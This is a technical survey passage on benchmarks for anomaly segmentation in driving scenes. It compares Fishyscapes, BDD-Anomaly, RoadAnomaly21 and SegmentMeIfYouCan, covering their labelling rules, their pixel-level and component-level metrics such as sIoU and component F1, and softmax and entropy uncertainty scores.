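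Scores fell sharply for all the density methods, but not for softmax or Bayesian DeepLab. The pasted objects also changed between the editions, but if the June objects had simply been harder, those two methods should have fallen too. In the 2019 paper, Blum and colleagues wrote only that density methods are sensitive to visual appearance. Their 2021 journal article concludes that these methods had been picking up traces of the blending. It adds that the cars and people pasted in for January 2020 made no difference to the density methods, which suggests that the June processing had removed most of the traces.

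The June results also agree better with those on the real images of Lost & Found. The minimum variant was far ahead of Bayesian DeepLab in March, but behind it in June and on Lost & Found. The density methods' false positive rates in June are within about three points of their rates on Lost & Found, although this may be partly a coincidence, because the two sets are difficult for different reasons.

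FS Static probably contains some traces too. The minimum variant's 62.1 there lies between its March and June scores on FS Web.

### Unfamiliar scenes and small objects

The side streets and car parks of Lost & Found look different from the streets of Cityscapes. Blum and colleagues found that where a scene looks unlike Cityscapes, the void classifier raises false alarms and the segmentation network mislabels things.

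Embedding density had an AP of 71.7 on this test set when Lis and colleagues scored only the road. With the whole image scored, no variant of the method got above 4.7. Scoring only the road makes anomalies a larger share of the pixels, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. Most of the method's false alarms must therefore come from off the road, where the buildings and yards differ from its training data. A car could ignore those false alarms if it first located the road exactly.

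Better blending didn't affect Bayesian DeepLab, but its false positive rate is more than twice as high on Lost & Found as on either edition of FS Web. In the journal article's examples, it misses small objects completely. According to Chan and colleagues, the average object in Lost & Found covers 0.13% of the image, which on a picture of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels is a square about 52 pixels wide. FS Static has roughly 45,000 anomalous pixels per image, which would make a square about 210 pixels wide if they all belonged to one object. Di Biase and colleagues write that the network often confidently labels a box on the road as road, so its uncertainty there is low and a method based on uncertainty has little signal for detecting the box.

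Dirichlet DeepLab's results are harder to explain. The 2019 paper interpreted its AP of 34.3 on Lost & Found as a sign that it can distinguish unknown objects from unfamiliar streets. But its AP on FS Web rose from 27.7 to 43.6 between March and June, and the journal article describes the method as very inconsistent and suggests that it may have overfitted to particular kinds of object.

### Fishyscapes after 2020

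The journal article covers five editions of FS Web, from March, June and September 2019 and January and October 2020, so new editions were already no longer appearing every three months. It is unclear whether the organisers still update the set. Bogdoll and colleagues listed it in 2023 as a third, completely withheld set, but recent papers tend to describe the benchmark as only FS Static and FS Lost & Found. Without new editions, Fishyscapes loses its only set with objects that nobody could prepare for.

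On the two fixed sets, the gap in raw AP has nearly closed. *OoDDINO* (2025), whose method works from coarse regions down to pixels, reports an AP of 95.3 on Static and 93.1 on Lost & Found, with false positive rates below 0.3% on both. These figures are hard to compare with those from 2019 without knowing which images were used. In the organisers' tests, one version of embedding density scored 39.2 on the 30 public Static images and 55.4 on the 1,000 hidden ones, though the ranking of methods was mostly the same on both.

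The public Static images have also changed over time because the organisers apply each improvement in blending to them. *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.fishyscapes*, from the pytorch-ood software library for tests of this kind, lists unblended, slightly blended and well blended versions of the pasted set. Judging by what happened to embedding density, scores on the unblended and well blended versions may measure quite different things.

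The Lost & Found figure also deserves more weight because of how methods are trained. According to Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, most leading methods now train on street images with objects pasted in from other datasets. FS Static tests them on much the same kind of image, so any pasting trace they learned would help them there but not on a real crate.

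### Rendered and generated anomalies

StreetHazards, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2019 partly as a response to Fishyscapes, avoids pasting by rendering anomalies together with a simulated street scene. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) counts 250 types of anomaly in it, compared with 12 in Fishyscapes, and argues that pasted objects give detectors an unnatural cue because their lighting and orientation don't match the scene. Rendered objects have the right lighting and orientation, which should make them harder to detect.

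The drop on FS Web in June 2019 supports the criticism of cut-outs. Blum and colleagues accept that rendering gives consistent lighting and plausible positions, but note that pictures of varied objects are much easier to get than detailed 3D models. Cut-outs also sit in real photographs, while a rendered street is entirely artificial and would differ somewhat from the images a network trained on Cityscapes has learned from. A simulated test therefore needs a network trained on simulated streets, and the resulting score doesn't carry over directly to a camera on a real car. Chan and colleagues reject both cut-outs and rendering, arguing that synthetic data does not represent real-world situations.

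Image generators could in principle supply unlimited new objects with matching light. Xia and colleagues use one, but for training. Their system generates an object with a diffusion model (the technique behind most text-to-image programs), cuts it out automatically, and blends it into a street image, taking account of position, size and light. Combined with a new training objective, this raised AP by about 5 points on average over several existing methods and test sets. That figure covers both changes, so the contribution of the generated objects can't be determined from it.

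The test set, ComsAmy, contains 468 real photographs from the internet showing 48 types of anomaly, and 218 of them were taken in rain, snow, fog, darkness or other bad conditions. Training on generated images and testing on real ones is sensible, because a method gains nothing in the test from having learned the generator's artifacts. A generated test set would need ordinary cars and people inserted by the same process as the anomalies and counted as normal, a control that FS Web introduced in 2020.

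## Which objects count as anomalies in BDD-Anomaly and RoadAnomaly

The makers of a test set of ordinary photographs have to decide which objects count as anomalies, a choice that doesn't arise when the anomaly is pasted or generated. In BDD-Anomaly, the anomalies are three ordinary classes that the network never saw in training. In RoadAnomaly, they are things outside the usual class list, such as cows. In the obstacle datasets, they are whatever stands on the road.

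### Holding out known classes

The anomalies in BDD-Anomaly are motorcycles, trains and bicycles. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) built the benchmark from the 8,000 images with pixel labels in BDD100K, a large American driving dataset that covers many kinds of weather and times of day. The 810 images that show any of these objects became the test set, and the rest were split into 6,280 for training and 910 for validation.

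BDD-Anomaly needs no new labels, and its photographs are real. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it is a stricter test than Lost and Found, where most of the test objects also appear in the training set. Its anomalies are also larger, covering 0.83% of the image on average, compared with 0.11% in Lost and Found.

The labels also keep their class names, so researchers can compare a network that never saw the missing classes in training with one that did. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (Sodano, Magistri and colleagues, 2024) presents a network that flags unknown pixels and sorts them into new, nameless classes. Its best-matching new classes overlap the real ones with an IoU of 62.4 for trains, 62.2 for motorcycles and 56.8 for bicycles. A network trained on all the BDD100K classes reaches 72.3, 69.3 and 60.9. This comparison isn't possible with a collection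 of web photographs that has no matching training images.

BDD-Anomaly mostly tests whether models detect bicycles. Hendrycks and colleagues count 10,229 bicycles, 4,296 motorcycles and 180 trains in BDD100K. Those totals must cover the whole dataset, since the test set has only 1,231 anomalous regions. If the proportions in the test set are similar, about 15 of its anomalous regions are trains.

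### Objections to BDD-Anomaly

Chan and colleagues left BDD-Anomaly out of their experiments for two reasons. Motorcycles, trains and bicycles are all Cityscapes classes, so most researchers start from networks already trained to recognise them. They also found several labelling mistakes, in which ordinary objects are labelled "train" or "bicycle".

The overlap with Cityscapes is a problem only for networks that haven't been retrained. Hendrycks and colleagues trained theirs on the reduced training set, so the three classes were new to those networks. But researchers can't test an existing Cityscapes network on BDD-Anomaly, which makes the benchmark much less convenient. The labelling mistakes are a harder objection to answer. Chan and colleagues show examples without estimating how common they are, and the set has so few trains that a handful of objects mislabelled as trains could matter.

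SegmentMeIfYouCan also criticizes BDD-Anomaly for low diversity, because it has three kinds of anomaly, compared with 26 in RoadAnomaly21. Hendrycks and colleagues had already argued that three categories can contain many individual objects, far more than Lost and Found has. That is true, but a method that detects many different bicycles may still miss other kinds of object, such as mattresses.

Holding out images with bicycles and motorcycles should also remove most riders from training, since most riders are on one or the other. Rider remains a known class, so flagging a rider in a test image counts as a false alarm, even though the method has hardly ever seen one. *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (2023) avoids this with a different split of BDD images, in which riders are novel too.

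### BDDAnomaly* and its scores

In 2021 Victor Besnier and colleagues proposed a variant, which Sodano and colleagues call BDDAnomaly*. It keeps the bicycle images in the training set, so only motorcycles and trains are unknown. This should restore most of the riders, but the objection about Cityscapes still applies, since that dataset has classes for both motorcycles and trains.

Sodano and colleagues report scores on both versions:

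| Method | AP, BDD-Anomaly | FPR95, BDD-Anomaly | AP, BDDAnomaly* | FPR95, BDDAnomaly* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (largest probability) | 3.7 | 24.5% | 80.1 | 63.5% |
| Dropout (disagreement between repeated runs) | 4.3 | 16.6% | 82.6 | 61.1% |
| Sodano and colleagues' network | 96.1 | 6.9% | 92.9 | 43.9% |

Taken at face value, the table shows that making bicycles a known class raises the AP of plain softmax more than twentyfold, while its false positive rate more than doubles. The change of classes is unlikely to explain this, because dropping the most common held-out class leaves fewer anomalous pixels, which would normally lower AP.

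A difference in scoring is more likely. The softmax and dropout figures for BDD-Anomaly match those in the 2019 paper, where Hendrycks and colleagues computed each measure per image and then averaged, so an image with one distant bicycle counts as much as an image with a train across it. Sodano and colleagues used the SegmentMeIfYouCan software for their own results. When they tried a softmax threshold on their own network, its AP on BDD-Anomaly was 46.9, not 3.7. Their full method still improved a lot on that, but the gap between 3.7 and 96.1 probably isn't a fair measure of progress.

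### Objects outside the class list

The original RoadAnomaly set, from *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019), has 60 web photographs of animals, rocks, lost tyres, rubbish bins and construction equipment on or near a road. Lis, Nakka and colleagues outlined the objects by hand with the help of a semi-automatic tool. Xia and colleagues count 21 types of anomaly in the set, covering 9.85% of the pixels. These objects are already unknown to a network trained on Cityscapes, so it doesn't need retraining.

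Lis and colleagues built RoadAnomaly to test a method that redraws the street from the network's predicted labels and flags places where the drawing doesn't match the photograph. They also ran the method on Lost and Found, scoring the whole image, and it flagged a garbage bin. They consider the bin a valid unexpected object, but the Lost and Found annotators had not marked it as an obstacle, so it counted as a false alarm. In RoadAnomaly, bins count as anomalies.

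RoadAnomaly21 is a revised version of this set. Chan and colleagues removed low-quality images and those without a clear road scene, corrected the labels, added void regions and collected 68 new images. At most 32 of the original 60 images can therefore be among the 100 test images, and scores on the two sets are not interchangeable. Lis and colleagues had announced the public release of their labels, so rougher versions of the hidden labels for up to a third of RoadAnomaly21 may already have been public.

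For ComsAmy, Xia and colleagues count an object outside the list as an anomaly only if it meets two more conditions. It must be in the driving area or able to get there, and it must be big or heavy enough to affect the car in a collision. A roadside billboard fails the first condition and a small twig fails the second, so both are void.

Under the obstruction rule, an object's class doesn't matter and its position does. The next table applies each rule to five cases.

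| Object | BDD-Anomaly | RoadAnomaly21 | ComsAmy | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle left in the lane | Anomaly | Normal | Normal | Obstacle |
| Adult crossing the road | Normal | Normal | Normal | Obstacle |
| Cow in the lane | Not tested | Anomaly | Anomaly | Obstacle |
| Cow in a field beside the road | Not tested | Anomaly | Anomaly, if it could reach the road | Not scored |
| Wheeled bin on the pavement | Not tested | Anomaly | Anomaly, if it could roll into the road | Not scored |

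Lost and Found doesn't fit any column because its annotators marked children as hazards but not adults. The RoadObstacle21 column follows the wording of the rule, but Chan and colleagues chose only obstacles that are also outside the class list, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a method would report an adult or a bicycle.

### Where "car" ends

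Chan and colleagues run a separate obstacle track partly because classes such as "car" have unclear boundaries. In the anomaly track, they mark ambiguous regions void but still count rickshaws, carriages and jet skis as anomalies. A network that confidently labels a rickshaw "car" therefore misses an anomaly, although a driver who mistook the rickshaw for a small car would probably behave sensibly.

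StreetHazards, the simulated companion to BDD-Anomaly, has a stranger version of the problem. One of its twelve training classes is "vehicle", but its inserted anomalies include fire trucks, tractors, trailers and motorcycles as well as whales and pirate ships. A network is therefore marked wrong for labelling a fire truck a vehicle, although the label is correct in ordinary English.

Sodano and colleagues suggest a less rigid answer, flagging the object and also naming the known class it most resembles. A planner could then expect something that resembles a car to move. They wrote a table of correct answers by hand, with "car" for motorcycles and "truck" for trains, and their network matched it on 58.9% of motorcycle pixels and 49.9% of train pixels. They used BDDAnomaly* for this because they couldn't think of a suitable answer for bicycles. The idea is sensible, but the accuracy is low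 for a planner to rely on, and people could still disagree about which known class an object most resembles.

### Void regions as training material

The void regions of Cityscapes appear in the training images, so they are not strictly unknown. Ordinary training ignores these pixels, but some methods learn from them.

The void classifier uses void regions as examples of the unknown, as does the network by Sodano and colleagues, who acknowledge that it would perform worse on a fully labelled dataset with no void regions. Chan and colleagues mark the void classifier as a method that needs outlier data, while Sodano and colleagues list their own network among the methods that don't, because its void pixels come from Cityscapes and not from an external dataset. Both descriptions are defensible, but some methods listed as working "without outlier data" have trained on a few real street anomalies.

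### The same model under different rules

The same network can get a perfect score or a terrible one depending on which objects count as anomalies. Suppose an image of 10,000 pixels has a cow on 100 of them, a bicycle on another 100 and road on the remaining 9,800. A network trained on the Cityscapes classes gives its highest anomaly scores to the cow. It classifies the bicycle with complete confidence and gives it the lowest anomaly scores in the image.

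| Rule | What counts as an anomaly | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the class list | Cow | 100 | 0% |
| Anything on the road | Cow and bicycle | 50.8 | 100% |
| Held-out classes, with the cow void | Bicycle | 0.5 | 100% |

The network's output is correct under its own class list. A car's software could also get both objects right under the obstruction rule by adding every known object on the road to the anomaly mask, but that step would not affect the score on a benchmark that evaluates only the anomaly map.

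Scores also vary by type of object, even when the definition of an anomaly stays the same. Chan and colleagues split RoadAnomaly21 into 59 images with only animals, 23 with only unusual vehicles and 11 with other objects such as cones and tents, leaving out the seven images that mix animals and vehicles.

| Method | AP, animals | AP, vehicles | AP, other | FPR95, animals | FPR95, vehicles | FPR95, other |
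|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised entropy | 92.2 | 79.0 | 51.6 | 7.2% | 17.8% | 18.3% |
| Image resynthesis | 51.4 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 26.5% | 25.6% | 55.1% |
| Embedding density | 43.9 | 30.3 | 24.2 | 63.2% | 88.4% | 58.4% |
| Void classifier | 32.2 | 42.3 | 23.1 | 66.9% | 39.2% | 70.3% |
| Softmax (largest probability) | 25.2 | 30.2 | 26.1 | 75.6% | 71.9% | 57.7% |

Maximised entropy, the best method in these early tests, trains a network to spread its class probabilities evenly on unfamiliar objects. Its AP of 85.5 on the whole set depends a lot on the animals, which appear in more than half the images. Its FPR95, which doesn't depend on the share of anomalous pixels, is also more than twice as high on vehicles as on animals. The 11 other images are too few to conclude much from.

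Chan and colleagues write that methods designed for anomaly segmentation generally do worse on vehicles. By AP, maximised entropy does worse on vehicles than on animals, but image resynthesis does slightly better. When the score counts connected regions instead of pixels, both methods do worse on vehicles. Maximised entropy falls from 41.9 on animals to 16.2 on vehicles, and image resynthesis falls from 16.4 to 6.1.

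### Longer class lists

Maximised entropy may detect animals so well because of the outlier images used to train it. These come from COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs, excluding any that show a Cityscapes class. COCO's classes include cows, sheep and horses, but not rickshaws or carriages. A cow on the road is outside the 19 Cityscapes classes, but the network has already learned to flag similar objects, so the cow isn't entirely new to it.

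Training a network on more classes changes which objects are anomalies for it. A network trained on COCO or the street-scene dataset Mapillary Vistas, which have longer class lists, may have a class for cows. If it labels a cow correctly and gives it a low anomaly score, this counts as a miss on RoadAnomaly21, just as it does on BDD-Anomaly when a Cityscapes network recognises a bicycle. To avoid this, the user would have to leave the extra classes out of the known set when computing the score, and would then be testing ordinary recognition of cows. Pretraining on web photographs makes the distinction between known and anomalous objects even less clear, since the training images may include thousands of cows before any street scenes.

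Chan and colleagues recommend a network trained on Cityscapes but let entrants choose their own network and training data. Two entries on the same leaderboard can therefore differ in which classes are unknown as well as in how they detect anomalies. Measuring the effect of the class list would require moving one class from unknown to known and keeping everything else the same. BDDAnomaly* comes close to this for bicycles, but the difference in scoring hides the effect.

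## SegmentMeIfYouCan and scoring by object region

Chan and colleagues released SegmentMeIfYouCan in 2021 because they thought that existing test sets of real images had too few kinds of anomaly and that only Fishyscapes had a trustworthy leaderboard. The team came from Wuppertal, Lausanne and Zurich and included Blum, first author on the Fishyscapes paper, and Lis, first author on the paper that introduced the original RoadAnomaly set. Their benchmark has new images and scores whole patches of pixels as well as individual pixels.

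### Two tracks with separate images

RoadAnomaly21, the test set of the anomaly track, consists of 100 web photographs, each of a different scene. Chan and colleagues describe them as a random sample of the openly licensed pictures that show a street with at least one anomaly and are of sufficient quality. Because the sample depends on what people photograph and share, it probably has more animals and fewer scraps of tyre than the roads do.

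RoadObstacle21, the test set of the obstacle track, contains staged photographs of objects that could plausibly end up on a street, taken on roads in Switzerland and Germany. SegmentMeIfYouCan describes both the objects and the backgrounds as strongly biased towards Europe.

| | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 100 | 327 |
| Types of object | 26 | 31 |
| Labelled regions | 262 | 388 |
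| Region sizes, in pixels | 122 to 883,319 | 18 to 77,435 |
| Anomalous share of all pixels | 13.83% | 0.12% |
| Area that counts | Whole image except void | Road only |
| Extra images with public labels | 10 | 30 |

Both sets have far fewer images than Lost and Found, but their images are less repetitive. In Chan and colleagues' comparison, one Lost and Found sequence contributes 18 frames to the test set, while a RoadObstacle21 sequence contributes at most six. When several RoadObstacle21 images show the same scene, the distance to the obstacle changes noticeably between them.

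### The labels

At least three people reviewed the labels of every image. On the obstacle track, the whole drivable surface counts as normal, even where its appearance varies, so flagging a crack or wet leaves counts as a false alarm.

*Segment Me If You Can*, a set of slides by Chan, Lis and colleagues, shows how much judgement it takes to label the benchmark. In one photograph, a carriage and its horses are labelled as the anomaly. A chair and some parasols in the background don't fit the 19 Cityscapes classes either, but they are labelled void, so flagging them doesn't affect a method's score. The gaps inside the carriage are also void, as is the gap in a basket on the obstacle track. These choices seem sensible, but outsiders can't check how consistently the annotators made them because the test labels are secret.

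The SegmentMeIfYouCan test images are public, so anyone can see which objects appear in them. Unlike in Fishyscapes, entrants run their methods on their own computers and submit the results. This arrangement was still in place in December 2025, when *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) described the leaderboard as the only way to get a score on the 100 test images.

For local experiments, researchers have only the 10 and 30 images with public labels, which are also all that pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.smiyc* provides. Scores on these images can differ greatly from the official ones. In Chan and colleagues' results, image resynthesis has an AP of 76.4 on the 10 public images and 52.3 on the 100 hidden ones. Road inpainting, which erases the road piece by piece, has an AP of 90.4 on the 30 public images and 52.6 on the 327 hidden ones. Chan and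 colleagues warn that the small sets aren't representative. Results reported as "SegmentMeIfYouCan" may be either kind of score.

### The night and snow images

Chan and colleagues also photographed 85 obstacle scenes at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms. They left these out of the main scores because the scenes are so unlike the Cityscapes training images. Their paper lists night among the conditions that RoadObstacle21 covers, but the seven kinds of road in the next table account for all 327 main images, so the night scenes appear only in the extra set.

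| Scene | Images | AP, maximised entropy | AP, road inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked road, snow beside it | 40 | 77.1 | 21.0 |
| Dark asphalt after rain, with leaves | 47 | 96.9 | 77.0 |
| Gravel | 33 | 98.6 | 88.4 |
| Grey asphalt | 66 | 94.8 | 93.5 |
| Motorway | 30 | 64.3 | 83.1 |
| Wet road reflecting the sun | 72 | 43.2 | 29.4 |
| Bricks | 39 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Night (excluded) | 85 together with snowstorm | 41.0 | 51.2 |
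| Snowstorm (excluded) | See night | 30.5 | 55.3 |

Scores can't be compared across rows, because the share of obstacle pixels probably differs between scenes, but within a row both methods are scored on the same images. Maximised entropy, the best method overall, is ahead on six of the seven main surfaces, while road inpainting is ahead on the motorway and both excluded groups. If the main score had included the 85 images, maximised entropy would probably still have come first, but with a smaller lead.

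Leaving out images taken at night or in snowstorms is defensible for a test of anomaly detection, since a method can fail in a snowstorm because the whole picture looks strange. It is harder to defend for a track whose stated purpose is to ensure the road ahead is free of hazards, because people also drive at night.

### What pixel scores neglect

Suppose a photograph has 10,000 anomalous pixels, of which a cow covers 9,700 and three loose tyres cover 100 each. A method that gives the cow's pixels the highest scores in the image but misses the tyres has failed to detect three of the four objects, yet its AP is at least 97%. Its FPR95 is 0% because the cow's pixels alone are enough to reach 95% recall.

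The sizes in the real test sets are more uneven than this. The largest region in RoadAnomaly21 has about 7,200 times as many pixels as the smallest, and in RoadObstacle21 the ratio is about 4,300. Chan and colleagues argue that in practice a car has to detect every anomalous region regardless of its size, so they count each region once in their region scores.

### Matching regions with sIoU

The benchmark software groups anomalous pixels into components, joining pixels that touch along a side or at a corner. It does this separately for the true labels and the method's mask, then checks how well the two sets of components overlap.

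The usual measure of overlap is IoU, the same ratio that mIoU averages over classes. For a true component k, let K̂(k) be all the predicted components that touch it, taken together. Then

IoU(k) = |k ∩ K̂(k)| / |k ∪ K̂(k)|

where the bars count pixels. The trouble comes when one prediction covers two objects standing close together. The pixels on the second object are correct, but they enlarge the union for the first object and lower its IoU. The adjusted measure, sIoU, leaves them out:

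sIoU(k) = |k ∩ K̂(k)| / |(k ∪ K̂(k)) \ A(k)|

Here A(k) contains the pixels of all the other true components, and the backslash means "without". Chan and colleagues took the idea from earlier work, which had computed it for predicted components, and applied it to the true ones.

In the paper's example, one prediction overlaps a larger and a smaller object. The paper reports only percentages, but these determine the ratios between the pixel counts. The counts in the next table are invented to match.

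| | Larger object | Smaller object |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels of the object that the prediction covers | 2,000 | 635 |
| Errors (missed pixels of the object, plus flagged pixels on neither object) | 299 | 293 |
| Flagged pixels on the other object | 635 | 2,000 |
| IoU | 2,000 / 2,934 = 68.2% | 635 / 2,928 = 21.7% |
| sIoU | 2,000 / 2,299 = 87.0% | 635 / 928 = 68.4% |

The two measures differ only in the third row, which IoU includes in the denominator and sIoU leaves out. If an object needs more than 50% overlap to count as found, the smaller one is found under sIoU but not under IoU. The smaller object is affected more because its neighbour adds 2,000 pixels to its union.

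### False regions and the F1 score

A true component counts as found (a true positive, TP) if its sIoU is above a threshold τ, and otherwise as missed (a false negative, FN). False alarms need a separate measure, because they don't belong to any true component. For a predicted component k̂, the positive predictive value is the share of its pixels that are truly anomalous:

PPV(k̂) = |k̂ ∩ K(k̂)| / |k̂|

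where K(k̂) is all the true components that it touches. The prediction counts as false (FP) if its PPV is τ or less. In the example above, at most 293 flagged pixels lie on neither object, so the PPV is about 90% or more and the prediction isn't a false alarm at any threshold in use. The counts then combine into the same F1 score that the benchmark uses for pixels:

F1(τ) = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FN + FP)

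On RoadObstacle21 with τ = 0.25, maximised entropy finds 252 of the 388 obstacles, misses 136 and produces 151 false regions. Its F1 is therefore 504 / (504 + 136 + 151) = 504 / 791, or 63.7%. A stricter threshold turns some of the hits into misses:

| τ | Found | Missed | False regions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 252 | 136 | 151 | 63.7 |
| 0.50 | 211 | 177 | 158 | 55.7 |
| 0.75 | 141 | 247 | 174 | 40.1 |

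The mean component F1 averages the scores at eleven thresholds, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. For maximised entropy it is 54.2.

In F1, hits and misses are counts of true regions, while false alarms are counts of predicted regions. If a method finds only a tenth of a crate and flags nothing outside it, the crate is a miss and there is no false alarm. If the method draws a mask ten times too large around the crate, that one mistake counts as both a miss and a false alarm. Breaking the crate into several fragments doesn't lower the score, provided that the fragments together cover enough of the crate and each lies mostly on it.

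Chan and colleagues call these measures insensitive to object size. Each region does get the same weight whatever its size, but small regions are harder to match. If a method marks a crate of 10 by 10 pixels with a mask one pixel too wide on every side, the mask has 144 pixels, and both sIoU and PPV are 100/144, or 69%. At the two strictest thresholds, 0.70 and 0.75, the crate counts as a miss and the mask as a false alarm. With the same one-pixel margin, a crate of 100 by 100 pixels reaches 96% and passes at every threshold.

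### Where the rankings disagree

The ranking of methods on RoadObstacle21 depends a lot on the measure. In the next table, sIoU is averaged over all true components and PPV over all predicted components. SynBoost, from Di Biase and colleagues, compares the photograph with a redrawn version and also uses the network's uncertainty.

| Method | AP | FPR95 | sIoU | PPV | Mean component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
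| Maximised entropy | 85.1 | 0.8% | 47.9 | 62.6 | 54.2 |
| SynBoost | 70.3 | 3.1% | 44.3 | 41.8 | 40.4 |
| Road inpainting | 52.6 | 47.1% | 57.6 | 39.5 | 40.2 |
| Image resynthesis | 37.2 | 4.7% | 16.6 | 20.5 | 9.5 |
| Softmax (largest probability) | 15.7 | 16.6% | 19.7 | 15.9 | 6.9 |
| Embedding density | 0.8 | 46.4% | 35.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

Road inpainting covers the obstacles best, with an sIoU nearly ten points above that of maximised entropy, but its mean component F1 is 14 points lower because it produces many more false regions. At τ = 0.25, it produces 580, compared with 151 for maximised entropy, although it misses only 79 obstacles, compared with 136.

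F1 weights a miss and a false region equally, which is a questionable choice for a car. Road inpainting finds 57 more obstacles but also produces 429 more false regions, so it is the better method if one missed obstacle is worse than about 7.5 false regions. Someone who thinks hitting a crate at speed is a hundred times worse than braking for a shadow should prefer it, but a carmaker might not, because a car that brakes for shadows may be hard to sell.

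Neither sIoU nor PPV is much use alone. Embedding density has the fourth-best sIoU of the eleven methods on this track but the worst AP. It covers many obstacles partly because it flags so much of the road, producing 10,972 false regions, about 34 per image. PPV does not penalise missed obstacles. On the filtered version of Lost and Found, plain softmax has a PPV of 62.2, almost the same as maximised entropy's 63.1, but at τ = 0.5 it misses 1,575 of the 1,709 obstacles.

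Component scores are also much lower than pixel scores. On RoadAnomaly21, maximised entropy has a pixel F1 of 77.4 at its best threshold but a mean component F1 of only 34.5. The paper's text gives the component F1 as 49%, but that appears to be the average sIoU, which is 49.2 in the results table. The paper's breakdown by object type gives a third value, 28.7, for the same 100 images. For image resynthesis, the corresponding pixel and component scores are 60.5 and 12.9. Chan and colleagues see this gap as evidence that pixel scores hide weaknesses on small objects. False alarms also explain part of the gap, since image resynthesis produces 1,187 false regions at τ = 0.25 on only 100 images.

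Rankings still differed by measure on the early 2024 leaderboard, where the methods were much stronger. Sodano and colleagues write that on 31 January 2024 their network ranked first on three of the benchmark's five measures, fourth on AP, and sixth on sIoU. The table compares it with two other entries, both of which used outlier training.

| Method | AP | FPR95 | sIoU | PPV | Mean component F1 |
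|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodano and colleagues' network | 90.2 | 3.8% | 54.5 | 61.9 | 63.6 |
| RbA | 94.5 | 4.6% | 64.9 | 47.5 | 51.9 |
| DenseHybrid | 78.0 | 9.8% | 54.2 | 24.1 | 31.1 |

Sodano and colleagues' network and DenseHybrid cover the true regions about equally well, but Sodano and colleagues' network has twice the component F1. Most of the difference must come from false regions. Its first place on three of the five metrics is therefore a little less impressive, because two of them, PPV and F1, both reward raising few false alarms. RbA leads on AP and on sIoU, the latter by ten points, and a reader who cares most about finding the whole object could reasonably rank it first.

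### Merging neighbouring objects

Chan and colleagues defend sIoU by arguing that a car needs to know where the anomalous regions are, and that how many there are matters less. If two crates lie side by side in the lane, the car has to avoid the area they cover, whether the software drew one outline or two. The labels also don't support counting, because they mark only which pixels are anomalous. Two cows that overlap in the picture form one region, while a cow behind a pole may form two.

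The adjusted score still penalizes a mask for covering road between objects. If two crates cover 100 pixels each and the mask also fills a gap of 50 pixels of road between them, each crate has an sIoU of 100/150, or 67%, and the mask has a PPV of 80%. Both crates count as found up to τ = 0.65 and as missed from 0.70 upwards. A method therefore loses more for filling a wide gap, which the car might have driven through, than for filling a narrow one.

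Still, sIoU hides counting errors, which can matter when the anomalies are animals. Ten sheep in one mask can count as ten hits and no false alarms, giving a perfect F1 score even though the software found one object instead of ten. A planner that tracks the mask as a single object can't predict that one sheep will turn back while the rest cross. Merging can also raise the F1 score slightly, because ten separate false spots on a wet road count as ten false alarms, but only as one if the method joins them into a single blob. *OoDIS* (2024) addresses the counting problem by labelling each object in RoadAnomaly21 separately, so methods have to tell them apart.

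The choice of overlap thresholds also affects the ranking. SynBoost and road inpainting are practically tied on mean component F1 on RoadObstacle21, at 40.4 and 40.2, but the tie conceals a reversal:

| Method | F1 at τ = 0.25 | F1 at τ = 0.50 | F1 at τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynBoost | 51.3 | 42.6 | 22.6 |
| Road inpainting | 48.4 | 41.8 | 25.8 |

SynBoost scores higher than road inpainting when a rough overlap is enough, but lower when the outline has to be accurate. Chan and colleagues give the eleven thresholds equal weight in the average, which they borrowed from common practice in object detection. For an emergency stop, the lower thresholds seem more relevant, because a mask on a quarter of a crate is already a reason to brake. Steering closely past the crate requires a mask that meets the higher thresholds.

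### How the mask affects the score

AP and FPR95 need only an anomaly score for each pixel, but component scores need a finished mask. The benchmark software applies its default threshold, then drops predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels on the obstacle track and 500 on the anomaly track. These size limits also depend on the test labels. Chan and colleagues encourage entrants to submit better masks of their own.

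Two entries with equally good anomaly scores can be far apart on component F1 if one of them draws better outlines. *Segment Every Out of Distribution Object* (2024) keeps the anomaly scores of existing methods but, instead of thresholding them, turns them into prompts for a general segmentation model, which outlines the whole object. This raised mean component F1 by about 40% on average across several benchmarks, including SegmentMeIfYouCan.

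Perhaps for this reason, later papers report different scores. *OoDDINO* uses sIoU, PPV and component F1 with the same formulas as the 2021 paper. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* reports only pixel measures, including the false positive rate at both 90% and 95% recall. *SAFe* (2026) reports only AP and FPR95 for SegmentMeIfYouCan and takes its object-level scores from OoDIS. The published pixel scores can't be used to compare how many obstacles these methods find in RoadObstacle21.

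## Softmax confidence and Bayesian uncertainty on real anomalies

The weakest methods in the SegmentMeIfYouCan results are among the simplest to build. They compute an anomaly score from the uncertainty of a network trained on ordinary streets, without any examples of anomalies. Most come from image classification, where they are used to detect whether a whole image shows something unfamiliar. Chan and colleagues applied the same calculations to every pixel.

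### Scores from a single network

The raw number that a segmentation network computes for each class is called a logit. With z for a logit and p for a softmax probability, the maximum softmax score of a pixel is

s = 1 − max_c p_c, where p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

The score is based on the observation that image classifiers tend to give a higher top probability to pictures they label correctly than to pictures of things outside their classes.

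Softmax entropy uses all 19 probabilities instead of only the largest:

H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

If a model assigns a pixel 50% probability of being car and 50% of being truck, the entropy is 0.69. If it assigns 50% to car and spreads the rest evenly over the remaining 18 classes, the entropy is 2.14, although the top probability is the same. Entropy should therefore distinguish pixels whose probability is split between two classes from those whose probability is spread over many.

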